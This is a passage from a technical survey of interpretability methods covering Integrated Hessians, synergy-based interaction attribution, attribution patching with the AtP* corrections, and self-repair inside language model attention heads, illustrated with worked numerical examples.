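For the AND gate *f* = *x₁x₂*, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so Γ₁₂ is the average of αβ, which is ½ × ½ = ¼. For Γ₁₁, the second derivative is zero, but the first derivative with respect to *x₁* is *x₂*, which equals αβ at each point on the path. So Γ₁₁ is also ¼, as are the other two entries.

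| Function | Each diagonal entry | Each pair entry | Each integrated-gradients score | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: *x₁x₂* | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1 |
| OR: *x₁* + *x₂* − *x₁x₂* | 3/4 | −1/4 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Average: (*x₁* + *x₂*)/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Integrated Hessians thus distinguishes three functions that have identical integrated-gradients scores. But it still assigns half of an AND gate's output to the diagonal, even though neither input does anything alone.

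The diagonal entry of ¼ correctly measures how much *x₁* contributed to its own integrated-gradients score, because that score, *x₁x₂*/2, depends on *x₁*. But Janizek and colleagues call the diagonal entry the "main effect" of an input after subtracting its interactions, and for the AND gate that should be zero. Their axioms allow the discrepancy because completeness constrains only the totals and self-completeness covers only inputs that don't interact.

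Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) call this leakage in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* and attribute it to both inputs varying together. Gradients are not the cause, because applying the Shapley value to itself also gives ¼ in all four places. In a small transformer that adds integers, Integrated Hessians gave a minus sign a score of its own, although the sign should have no effect without the number that follows it.

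Their alternative keeps input *i* at its real value and measures how its attribution changes as the other inputs are restored from the baseline. The score for *i* alone is its attribution with every other input at the baseline. For the AND gate, this score is 0 and the two directed pair scores are ½ each. The drawback is that the user must run the attribution method on many masked versions of the input.

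### Dividing a product of powers

If the diagonal always took half of an interaction, doubling the pair scores would fix the problem. The share varies, however, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, worked out how. They define a *synergy function* for every group of inputs *S*:

$$\sigma_S(x)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}f(x_T),$$

where *x_T* keeps the real values of the inputs in *T* and sets the others to the baseline. For two inputs, this is the interaction defined earlier, now treated as a function of continuous values. It is zero whenever any member of the group is at its baseline. With a baseline of 0, for example, the function *a* + *bx₁*² + *c* sin *x₂* + *dx₁x₂*² has a constant synergy of *a*, single synergies of *bx₁*² and *c* sin *x₂*, and a pair synergy of *dx₁x₂*². Every function splits into synergies in exactly one way, so interaction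 methods, like the fourteen attribution methods that Deng and colleagues compared, differ in how they divide them.

An analytic function equals its Taylor series, which is a sum of products of powers such as *x*₁*x*₂². A linear gradient method scores a sum by adding the scores of its terms, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also require the scores of longer and longer Taylor polynomials to converge to the score of the function itself. Under these two conditions, how the method divides products of powers determines all its scores for analytic functions.

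Suppose that a product raises each input *i* to the power *mᵢ* and that the exponents add up to *M*. Integrated gradients divides the product in proportion to the exponents, so input *i* receives *mᵢ*/*M* of it. Applying the method again multiplies this score by *mⱼ*/*M*, so Γᵢⱼ receives *mᵢmⱼ*/*M*² of the product. This share is the probability of drawing input *i* and then input *j* in two independent draws, where each draw picks input *i* with probability *mᵢ*/*M*. The diagonal entries correspond to drawing the same input twice.

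In the table, a pair's share includes both of its entries. The last column shows *Sum of Powers*, a method that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn designed to avoid this problem.

| Product | Integrated Hessians, single inputs | Integrated Hessians, each pair | Sum of Powers, each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x₁x₂* | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| *x₁x₂*² | 1/9, 4/9 | 4/9 | 1 |
| *x₁*¹⁰⁰*x₂* | 98.0%, 0.01% | 1.96% | 100% |
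| *x₁x₂x₃* | 1/9 each | 2/9 | 1/3 |

The third row is hard to defend as a convention, because the function is zero unless both inputs are present, yet the method reports 98% of it as the separate effect of *x₁*. The method also credits single inputs in the majority vote from the previous section. When the vote is written as *x₁x₂* + *x₁x₃* + *x₂x₃* − 2*x₁x₂x₃*, the method assigns 1/18 to each pair and 5/18 to each single input, although no input has any effect alone.

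Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also propose an augmented version of Integrated Hessians that assigns single and pair synergies directly to their own groups and uses the original rule only to divide products of three or more inputs. But computing the pair synergies requires masking every pair, so the number of model runs is again quadratic in the number of inputs. They doubt that any one method is best and recommend choosing by purpose.

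*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) extends the method to larger groups. It treats integrated gradients for input *i* as an operator *Aᵢ* that turns one function into another. Integrated Hessians is then *AᵢAⱼf*, and *AᵢAⱼAₖf* gives third-order scores. The operators are linear and can be applied in any order, and summing over the last index recovers the scores one order lower.

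To test this, they fitted a Gaussian process (a flexible statistical model) to 500 noisy samples of 3*x₁x₂x₃* + *x₄* + *x₅* + *x₅x₆* + *x₆x₇x₈*, and the second- and third-order scores recovered the expected interactions. On a model of house prices in Taipei, the second-order scores linked distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and latitude, but there were no known interactions to compare these results with.

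Higher orders also reduce leakage. At order *L*, single inputs together still receive 2¹⁻ᴸ of *x₁x₂*, which is half at order two and a quarter at order three. But the number of entries grows as *n*ᴸ.

### What happens at a ReLU

The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero between its kinks, so the formula for a pair always gives zero. For example, ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂* − 1) matches the AND gate when each input is 0 or 1. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the pair entries are zero and the first-derivative terms make each diagonal entry 0.153. The total is 0.307 instead of 1, which violates completeness. The missing part comes from the kink where *x₁* + *x₂* = 1.

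Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth function, SoftPlus:

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}_\beta(x)=\frac1\beta\log\bigl(1+e^{\beta x}\bigr).$$

Here β, which is unrelated to the path variable above, sets how sharply the curve bends. Larger values bring it closer to ReLU. The second derivative is now a bump around the old kink. As β grows, the bump becomes taller and narrower, but its area stays at 1, so the interaction doesn't disappear. In the example, each pair entry is about 0.169 at β = 10 and approaches 0.173 as β increases. The diagonal entries approach 0.327, and the total is 1 again.

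The pair's combined share is therefore about 0.35, compared with 0.5 for *x₁x₂*, although the two functions agree at all four corners. Shapley indices use only the corners, so they give both functions identical scores. Integrated Hessians also depends on what the model does between the baseline and the input, at points that may be unrealistic.

The replacement requires no retraining, and Janizek and colleagues cite a proof by Dombrowski and colleagues that it barely changes a trained network's outputs or first-order attributions. It also makes the integral easier to approximate. Janizek and colleagues proved that, for a single SoftPlus unit with *d* inputs, the number of points needed for an error of ε grows at most in proportion to *d*β²/ε. Randomly initialized networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers also needed fewer points when β was smaller. But a smaller β moves the smoothed network further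 from the original, so faster computation makes the explanation less faithful to the original model. Networks that already use smooth activation functions, including the DistilBERT language model in their experiments, don't need the replacement.

The XOR function, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on, shows why the path matters. In a network trained to compute it, integrated gradients gave the same scores to (0, 0) and (1, 1), since both produce the baseline output. Integrated Hessians gave a negative interaction at (1, 1). The Hessian at the input itself missed the interaction because the network was flat around all four data points.

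### Finding known interactions in simulated data

The main quantitative test used data with known interactions. Janizek and colleagues drew 10 independent normal features and made the label a weighted sum of interactions between 20 of the 45 possible pairs. They repeated this with five kinds of interaction, namely the product, the maximum, the minimum, the cosine of the sum, and the hyperbolic tangent of the sum. A three-layer network learned the labels almost perfectly. Each method then ranked the interactions, and the researchers replaced the top-ranked ones in the labels with noise, retraining the network five times at each step. A better ranking should make the error rise faster.

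Integrated Hessians beat two earlier methods, Neural Interaction Detection and Contextual Decomposition, as well as the Hessian computed at the input. According to the main text, it outperformed all existing methods on every kind of interaction. But in the appendix it tied with a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, so its advantage over that index is speed.

A second experiment used five features, and its labels were sums of either ten products or ten minimum and maximum terms. It compared each method's ranking with the true ranking by rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement.

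| Rank correlation with the true interactions on individual predictions | Products | Minimum and maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 0.991 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index (exact) | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| Hessian at the input | 0.008 | −0.086 |
| Contextual Decomposition | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The Hessian's low score on products is odd, because in an exact sum of products, multiplying the Hessian entry for two inputs by both inputs gives their term exactly. The weak results for minimum and maximum may come partly from how the correct answer was defined, since terms like max(*x₁*, *x₂*) also contain the inputs' separate effects, which a good interaction score should leave out. When the researchers averaged the sizes of the scores over all samples, Integrated Hessians, the Shapley index and the Hessian all ranked the interactions perfectly on both datasets.

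None of these tests would detect leakage in products. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Hessians assigns half of the interaction in every product of two inputs to the diagonal, so the ranking doesn't change.

### Movie reviews, drugs and patients

Janizek and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT to classify the sentiment of movie reviews, reaching 91% accuracy, and compared it with a small convolutional network that reached 82%. Given "this movie was not bad", DistilBERT predicted positive sentiment with 98.2% confidence, and its interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive. The convolutional network predicted negative sentiment with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, including the one between "movie" and "not".

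In another example, DistilBERT behaves somewhat like an OR gate. It was 99.81% confident that "a bad movie" was negative and 99.84% confident about "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". One negative adjective is nearly enough for full confidence, so each extra one adds little, and the adjectives interact positively. Some scores make less sense, such as a negative interaction between "a" and "good". The researchers suggest that this could reflect saturation, interactions among more than two words, or a strange pattern that the model learned. These examples don't establish how often the scores are right.

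The drug experiment comes closest to a test against real interventions. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on 12,362 measurements of how patients' leukemia cells responded to pairs of drugs. The drug Venetoclax had the largest attributions, but its effect varied between samples, and Integrated Hessians linked part of this variation to a negative interaction with Artemisinin. Janizek and colleagues checked this with measurements of each drug alone, which the network had never received. They used these to calculate whether the two drugs had reinforced or weakened each other in each sample. The interaction scores were higher where the drugs had reinforced each other (*p* = 0.00023). This is good evidence that the network and the method together detected a real interaction, though it covers only one pair of drugs.

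They also studied two smaller tabular datasets. A network trained on 238 heart patients classified 87% of another 60 correctly. Its scores showed a negative interaction between being female and having calcium in more of the major blood vessels, which the researchers connect to the under-recognition of heart disease in women. The other dataset contained 17,898 radio signals, 1,639 of them from pulsars. There, the strongest interaction between two features appeared in the range where a plot of the training data showed the second feature helped separate the classes.

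### Archipelago's objection

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, objected that interaction scores are hard to interpret as attributions. The words "bad" and "awful" together make a review negative, yet their interaction score is positive. The paper's framework, Archipelago, therefore separates finding interactions from scoring them.

The first part, ArchDetect, computes the second difference for each pair twice, once with all other inputs present and once with all of them absent, and averages the squares. Squaring prevents positive and negative interactions from canceling, so ArchDetect would find the pairs in the majority vote. It then merges overlapping pairs into groups that share no inputs. The second part, ArchAttribute, scores each group by its total effect, the output with only that group present minus the output at the baseline.

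Tsang and colleagues justify this score with a *set attribution* axiom. The axiom applies to a function that is a sum of parts, where each part depends on its own separate group of inputs and equals zero somewhere. It requires each group's score to equal the value of its part. In *x₁x₂* + *x₃*, the group {*x₁*, *x₂*} should score *x₁x₂* and the group {*x₃*} should score *x₃*.

As a counterexample to Integrated Hessians and several other methods, they give

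$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_3+1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+1 .$$

They assign ReLU(*x₁* + *x₃* + 1) to the first and third inputs and ReLU(*x₂*) + 1 to the second. They argue that Integrated Hessians always gives *x₂* a score of zero because the second derivative with respect to *x₂* is zero.

The example has two problems. The axiom doesn't apply to ReLU(*x₂*) + 1 because that function is never zero, and dividing the constant differently between the two parts doesn't help. Dropping the constant fixes this. The claim about *x₂* is a more serious mistake because it ignores the first-derivative term on the diagonal. If *x₂* goes from 0 to 1, that term equals 1, which is the change in ReLU(*x₂*).

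More narrowly, a pair score is still not the pair's total effect. Tsang and colleagues note that integrated gradients can satisfy their axiom if one adds up the scores within each group. This also works for Integrated Hessians with smoothed activations because, by completeness, all the entries within a separate group, including the diagonal ones, add up to the group's total effect.

The distinction also explains their results on BERT, where they measured how well each method's phrase scores correlated with human ratings of the phrases' sentiment. The correlation was 0.836 for ArchAttribute, 0.286 for the Shapley-Taylor index and 0.128 for Integrated Hessians. It was 0.737 for summed integrated gradients, which has no interaction scores. Because the human ratings cover a phrase's total sentiment, the low correlation is not evidence that Integrated Hessians measures interactions badly. Janizek,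 Sturmfels and Lee (2021) make the same distinction in the journal version of *Explaining Explanations*, where they describe ArchAttribute as a Shapley value for groups and compare their method only with ArchDetect.

### Cost as the number of inputs grows

The Hessian for *n* inputs has *n*(*n* + 1)/2 different entries, or about 50 million for the 100-by-100-pixel image. A Hessian-vector product, which multiplies the Hessian by one direction using an extra backward pass, gives one row without building the matrix. The full matrix takes *n* such products at every point on the path. Janizek and colleagues found that about 50 points were enough for most problems and fewer than 300 always sufficed.

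Computation time therefore grows roughly in proportion to *n* times the number of points, while the number of runs needed to test every pair by masking grows in proportion to *n*². In a comparison with 5, 50 and 500 features, Integrated Hessians was slower than existing methods with few features but became more practical as the number grew. With 500 features, the sampled Shapley interaction index would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 predictions.

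The gradient method has no clear advantage for short texts. Because only the total for each pair of words matters, it needs just one product per word at each point. With the 256 points used for DistilBERT, a 15-word review still requires 3,840 products, compared with 887 ordinary model runs for Faith-Shap.

One way to save computation is to skip the path. *H-Sets* (2026) looks for interactions in image classifiers by checking whether the mixed second derivative at the image itself exceeds a threshold. This needs the Hessian at only one point, but it risks the failure in the XOR example, where the network was flat at every data point, so the Hessian was zero at each of them.

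## Important components that attribution patching overlooks: AtP*

Attribution patching (AtP) relies on the gradient at a single point, so it can also fail in flat regions like those in the XOR example. Kramár and colleagues found two common situations in which AtP gives an important component a score close to zero, and proposed a corrected version, AtP*.

### From pruning to patching

Researchers first multiplied gradients by activations to decide which parts of a network to delete. To make image classifiers run faster, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, scored each feature map (the grid of values that one filter computes from an image) by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the loss. This score estimates how much the loss would change if the activation were zero. They assumed that the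 feature maps were independent, and dropped the second-order remainder mainly because it takes so much computation. To allow for some dependence, they removed one feature map at a time, retraining briefly and recomputing the scores after each removal.

Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1990, kept the second-order term and ignored the first-order term because training drives the gradient toward zero. Molchanov and colleagues replied that the first-order term averages to zero across examples but its absolute value doesn't, so the absolute value is still informative.

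Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied the same score to attention heads. They also found that the effects of removing heads one at a time poorly predict the effect of removing many. In a translation model, only 8 of the encoder's 96 self-attention heads made a significant difference when removed alone, and half of those removals improved the translations. Yet performance dropped sharply once they removed more than about 20% of all the model's heads. Ordering the removals by the gradient scores worked better than ordering them by each head's measured individual effect.

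Nanda developed attribution patching during a project at Anthropic in February and March 2022. Instead of setting an activation to zero, it substitutes the value from another prompt. In the notation of Kramár and colleagues, the estimated effect of patching component *n* is

$$\hat I(n)=\bigl(n(x^{\text{noise}})-n(x^{\text{clean}})\bigr)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial n}\bigg|_{x^{\text{clean}}} .$$

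Here *x*ᶜˡᵉᵃⁿ is a prompt on which the behavior occurs, *x*ⁿᵒⁱˢᵉ is the other prompt, and 𝓛 is a measure of the output, such as the negative log probability of the right answer. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates over a set of prompt pairs, so that positive and negative effects on different prompts don't cancel.

Nanda estimated how much computation attribution patching saves on GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes about as much computation as four, so it is 30,000 times faster. For the neurons of Chinchilla 70B, attribution patching replaces billions of forward passes.

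Nanda recommended using the estimates as a filter and then checking the highest-scoring components with real patches. This check catches each false positive with one extra forward pass, but it misses false negatives because those components score too low to be checked. Kramár and colleagues therefore concentrated on false negatives.

### How good is the straight line?

The approximation works best for small components. In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that it closely matched the effects of real patches to head outputs, queries, keys and values. It did badly on the first MLP layer and on the whole residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to.

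Part of the reason is layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it enters a layer. Kramár and colleagues analyze a toy model that only divides a vector by its length. If a patch replaces (1, 0) with (0, 1), the output becomes (0, 1), but the linear estimate is (1, 1). Nanda suggested treating the length as a constant, which makes this estimate exact but makes others worse. For example, replacing (1, 0) with (0.8, 0) doesn't change the output, but the constant-length estimate is (0.8, 0).

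Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the method to edges, the connections between components. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the real effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects. The estimates were still useful for ranking edges. On two of three tasks, they recovered known circuits better than ACDC did, a slower method that actually patches the edges.

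### Saturated attention

An attention head reads information from earlier positions in the text. It multiplies the *query* vector of the current position by the *key* vector of each position it can read from. The softmax function turns the resulting numbers, called logits, into attention weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, its weight is a sigmoid of its logit, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends.

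Suppose a position has an attention weight of 0.9997, or log-odds of 8. A patch to its key lowers the log-odds by 10, to −2, and the weight falls to 0.12. If the loss rises by 2 for each unit of attention that moves elsewhere, the patch raises it by 1.76. But the slope of the sigmoid at 8 is only 0.000335, so attribution patching predicts a rise of 0.0067, about 260 times too small. The second derivative is tiny there too, so adding the second-order term would only raise the estimate to 0.04.

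A patch in the other direction causes the opposite error, an overestimate. At log-odds of 0, the slope is 0.25, so a patch that adds 10 to the log-odds appears to add 2.5 to the weight, which can't rise by more than 0.5. Checking the top components with real patches catches such overestimates.

Kramár and colleagues correct the saturation error by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. For queries, the steps are:

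1. Run the model on both prompts and save the queries from the noise prompt.
2. Combine each saved query with the keys from the clean prompt, and apply the softmax to get the patched attention weights.
3. Subtract the clean weights.
4. Multiply the differences by the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention weights, and add the results.

In the example, this gives the correct answer of 1.76, because the loss there is linear in the attention weight.

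Keys take more work because a single key affects the attention of every later position. Recomputing all the weights separately for each key would take computation proportional to *T*³ for a prompt of *T* tokens. There is a shortcut, though. When one logit changes, the other weights keep their proportions to one another, so the change in the whole vector of weights *a* is

$$\Delta a=\frac{\Delta a_t}{1-a_t}\,(e_t-a),$$

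where *aₜ* is the weight on the patched key and *eₜ* is the vector with a 1 at position *t* and 0 elsewhere. It is therefore enough to compute one new weight for each query and key, which takes computation proportional to *T*². The correction for all queries and keys together takes less than two forward passes.

This correction still treats the rest of the model as linear, and Zhang and Wang later found that local corrections like it miss curvature further downstream. For neurons, Kramár and colleagues reduced the problem by scoring the value after the activation function rather than before it, so the estimate doesn't have to approximate that function.

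Another remedy is to average the gradient along a path, as integrated gradients does. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a version for edges, EAP-IG, whose path is the straight line between the input embeddings of the two prompts. It requires several gradient calculations, but it isn't limited to correcting errors from the softmax.

The output measure can also be flat. One common choice, the KL divergence between the outputs of the patched and unpatched models, is zero when nothing has changed and can't go below zero. It is therefore at its minimum for the unpatched model, so every gradient there is zero. Syed and colleagues point out that attribution patching can't work with this measure, and recomputing the attention softmax wouldn't help.

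### Effects that cancel

A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. If these effects have opposite signs, a small error in either can reduce the estimated total effect to near zero.

Suppose that patching a component has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, for a total of +0.10. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.999 = 0.001, which is 100 times too small.

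GradDrop, the other correction in AtP*, breaks up this cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's *L* layers. Each time, it sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, which removes every path that passes through that layer. It then combines the absolute values of the resulting estimates:

$$\hat c(n)=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\bigl|\hat I_{\ell}(n)\bigr| .$$

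The divisor is *L* − 1 because removing the component's own layer always gives zero.

Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Removing that layer leaves only the direct effect, 1.00. Removing the component's own layer gives 0, and removing any of the other ten leaves the estimate at 0.001. The sum is 1.01, and dividing by 11 gives 0.092, which is close to the true effect of 0.10 only by coincidence. With 36 layers, the result would be 0.03, which is still about 30 times the original estimate and probably large enough to get the component checked.

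GradDrop should change little for most components. A component's effect usually depends on only a few later layers, so most of the *L* estimates equal the original one. The result can greatly exceed the original only if different paths largely cancel. Kramár and colleagues argue that GradDrop could fail to expose a cancellation but is unlikely to, citing their experiments, in which it either reduced the number of false negatives or left it unchanged.

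GradDrop adds *L* backward passes, or about half as many if the implementation reuses intermediate results. It discards the sign of each effect, so the scores can't show whether two components work together or against each other. Kramár and colleagues leave GradDrop out for edges because scoring each edge separately already reveals paths that cancel.

### Finding the largest effects in Pythia

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used three individual prompt pairs:

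- "City: Barcelona, Country: Spain" and the same text with Beijing and China, where the model predicts the country.
- "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to Jessica" and a version in which Ashley gives the drink to Michael.
- Two unrelated passages from The Pile, a large collection of text.

The experiments also used 120 pairs made from the sentence about the bar, using six names, and 100 pairs that test whether the model chooses "a" or "an". The components were neurons in some experiments and the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads in others. Each component was counted separately at each token position.

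The paper's main measure was the *cost of verified recall*, the total number of forward passes needed to find the *K* components with the largest true effects. A method first estimates the effects of all components, and the experimenter then actually patches them, starting with the highest estimate. A perfect ranking would find the top three in three passes. If a method ranks one of those three 5,000th, finding them all takes at least 5,000 passes.

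The alternatives used no gradients. The simplest method patched components one by one in random order. Two others patched whole groups and then searched the groups with the largest effects, which can fail if members of a group have opposite effects. The last, *subsampling*, patched many random subsets and compared the results.

Plain attribution patching outperformed all of these, and AtP* did even better. For attention components in Pythia-12B on the Barcelona prompt, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. Many of the components that plain AtP missed were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights a lot, as one would expect if saturation had hidden them. For neurons, GradDrop recovered the largest misses. Such misses were rare, since the methods needed much less compute to find 90% of the important components than to find all of them.

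To check that cancellation was why attribution patching missed these neurons, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. A ratio well above 1 means that indirect effects offset most of the direct one. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The three largest misses that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two fit the explanation well. The third neuron had no direct effect to cancel, but its effects along two indirect paths may have canceled each other. GradDrop can reveal that too, because removing a layer can remove one path and leave the other.

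Attribution patching did only slightly worse on the unrelated passages than on the matched prompts. GradDrop helped less on the larger sets of prompts, because cancellation depends heavily on the prompt and averaging over prompts already reduces its effect. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend different versions for different purposes.

| Setting | Recommended version |
|---|---|
| One prompt pair | AtP*, with both corrections |
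| Attention components, many prompt pairs | AtP with the recomputed softmax |
| Neurons, many prompt pairs | Plain AtP |

These tests measured how well the methods rank components, not how accurate the estimated sizes are or how often unimportant components score highly. Nearly all of them used noising. In a brief test of denoising on the sentences about the bar, AtP* did noticeably worse, and Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation.

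Real patches are also an imperfect standard, because if later layers compensate for a patched component, its total effect is small even though its direct effect is large. GradDrop may partly offset this, because one of its estimates removes the compensating layer. A related problem is self-repair within attention, which a later method called GIM addresses.

### Bounding what was missed

AtP* can still miss components, and patching every component to check would require the computation that AtP* is meant to save. Kramár and colleagues therefore use subsampling to estimate how large the remaining misses could be. They set aside the components that AtP* ranks highest, 1,024 in their examples, and patch random subsets of the rest, including each component with a small probability *p*. They use the same patches to estimate every remaining component's effect, which they calculate as the average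 effect of the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't.

A statistical test then turns the estimates into a bound. Kramár and colleagues test the hypothesis that some remaining component has an effect of at least θ, and the bound is the smallest θ at which they can reject it at a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%. In one example, the bound reached the size of the largest real miss fairly early. In another, where there was no large miss, it kept falling as they added samples. For a large set of prompts, this procedure takes far less computation than patching 1,024 components on every pair.

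The method assumes that the effect of patching a subset is roughly the sum of its members' individual effects. Kramár and colleagues calculated what happens if pairs of components also interact. With σₙₘ as the interaction between components *n* and *m*, the expected estimate is

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\hat I(n)\bigr]=I(n)+p\sum_{m\neq n}\sigma_{nm} .$$

The error is therefore *p* times the component's total interaction with all the others. They set *p* to 1% and 3%, after finding early on that larger values consistently did worse.

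A small *p* doesn't guarantee a small error, because a component may interact with thousands of others. Suppose a component has a true effect of 0.1 and an interaction of −0.001 with each of 10,000 others. The interactions add up to −10, so at *p* = 1% the error is −0.1 and the expected estimate is zero. More samples would bring the estimate closer to zero, so the test would give the wrong answer with higher confidence. Lowering *p* reduces the error, but each component then appears in fewer subsets, which makes its estimate noisier. The test also assumes that the subset effects are roughly normally distributed, which Kramár and colleagues expect if effects are additive. They suggest that a bootstrap test may be more reliable, though it takes more computation.

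Even when the bound is correct, it applies only to individual components, so it can be low when a pair of components has a large joint effect. For example, if both units of an OR gate are among the remaining components, patching both lowers the output by 1. But at *p* = 1%, only one subset in 10,000 contains both, and the expected estimate for each unit is only −0.01.

### Better single scores, no pair scores

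AtP* reduces the slope error but not the additivity error, because it aims to estimate the effect of patching one component at a time. Even the attention calculation that it redoes exactly contains an interaction, because each logit is the product of a query and a key. Suppose for simplicity that both are single numbers, equal to 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the other prompt. Patching the query, the key or both lowers the logit from 4 to 0. AtP* calculates each individual drop correctly, but it keeps the other vector at its clean value each time, so adding the two results gives a drop of 8 instead of 4.

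Nanda acknowledges that attribution patching neglects interaction terms. In GPT-2 small, for example, some attention heads copy a name that has appeared only once in the sentence. This requires a query with information about which name is repeated and keys with information about where the names are. If the model is run on an unrelated text that provides neither, restoring only the query or only the keys has no effect, with either real patches or gradients.

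Nanda suggests patching in the components already known to matter and then computing the gradients in that altered run. If one unit of an OR gate is already patched, for example, the gradient shows that the other matters. This requires a new backward pass for every set of components patched in, and the researcher must already know all but one of the components that matter together.

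## Attention that compensates for its own loss: interaction-aware backpropagation

Patching either unit of an OR gate alone has no effect, so even a method that predicts single patches perfectly scores both units zero. Language models seem to contain many such structures, because the rest of a model often compensates when an experimenter removes one component. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this self-repair also happens inside a single attention head, where it makes gradients vanish. The paper's method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass so that the scores come closer to the effect of removing several interacting units together.

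### Backup heads, the Hydra effect and rescaling

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes an early example of self-repair in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John at the store. Attention heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output. If an experimenter disables them, other heads that normally don't copy the name start doing so.

A simplified version of this arrangement is an OR gate. Let *a* be 1 if the name mover is intact and *b* be 1 if the backup is intact. The backup acts only when the name mover is missing, so the output is *a* + (1 − *a*)*b*, which equals *a* + *b* − *ab*. AtP* can't help here, because the true effect of removing either head alone is zero.

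In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behavior in whole layers of Chinchilla 7B. They compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is the amount that the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted word (its score before the model computes probabilities). The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer may also disrupt later layers and should therefore do at least as much damage.

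In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading word, lowered it less after the removal. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Chinchilla 7B compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected as the cause.

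Some self-repair involves no backup component at all. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from several families of models on ordinary text. Before the output, layer normalization divides the residual stream by a factor *S* that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor *S′* is smaller and every remaining contribution grows. If nothing else responds, the logit changes by

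$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Bigl(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Bigr)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose that a head adds 0.5 to a logit of 15, and that *S*/*S′* is 1.02 after its removal. The rescaling adds 0.30 and the loss of the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They treat this as a rough figure, because self-repair varied widely from word to word and sometimes exceeded the original effect.

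Partial repair is a limited problem for finding important components. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out when their measured effects shrink by a large fraction. The softmax in an attention head can cause complete repair, which is worse because it hides a component entirely.

### Two positions with the same information

An attention head's output is an average of the *value* vectors at the positions it reads from, weighted by the attention weights. In Edin and colleagues' example, the weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the values are (1, 1, 0). Removing a position's attention logit moves its weight to the remaining positions.

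| Attention logits removed | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 |
| First | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Second | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| First and second | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

The gradients miss this as well. Write *aⱼ* for the attention logits, *sⱼ* for the weights and *gⱼ* for the slope of the model's output *z* with respect to weight *sⱼ*. Raising *aⱼ* raises its own weight at the rate *sⱼ*(1 − *sⱼ*) and lowers every other weight *sₖ* at the rate *sₖsⱼ*. The chain rule therefore gives

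$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}=g_j\,s_j(1-s_j)-\sum_{k\neq j}g_k\,s_k\,s_j .$$

The weights add up to 1, so 1 − *sⱼ* is the sum of all the other weights. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}=s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k).$$

In the example, the slopes *g* are (1, 1, 0). For the first position, the second position contributes 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0, and the third contributes 0 × (1 − 0) = 0. The gradient is zero, although the slope with respect to the weight itself is 1, because more attention to the first position raises the output by as much as less attention to the second lowers it.

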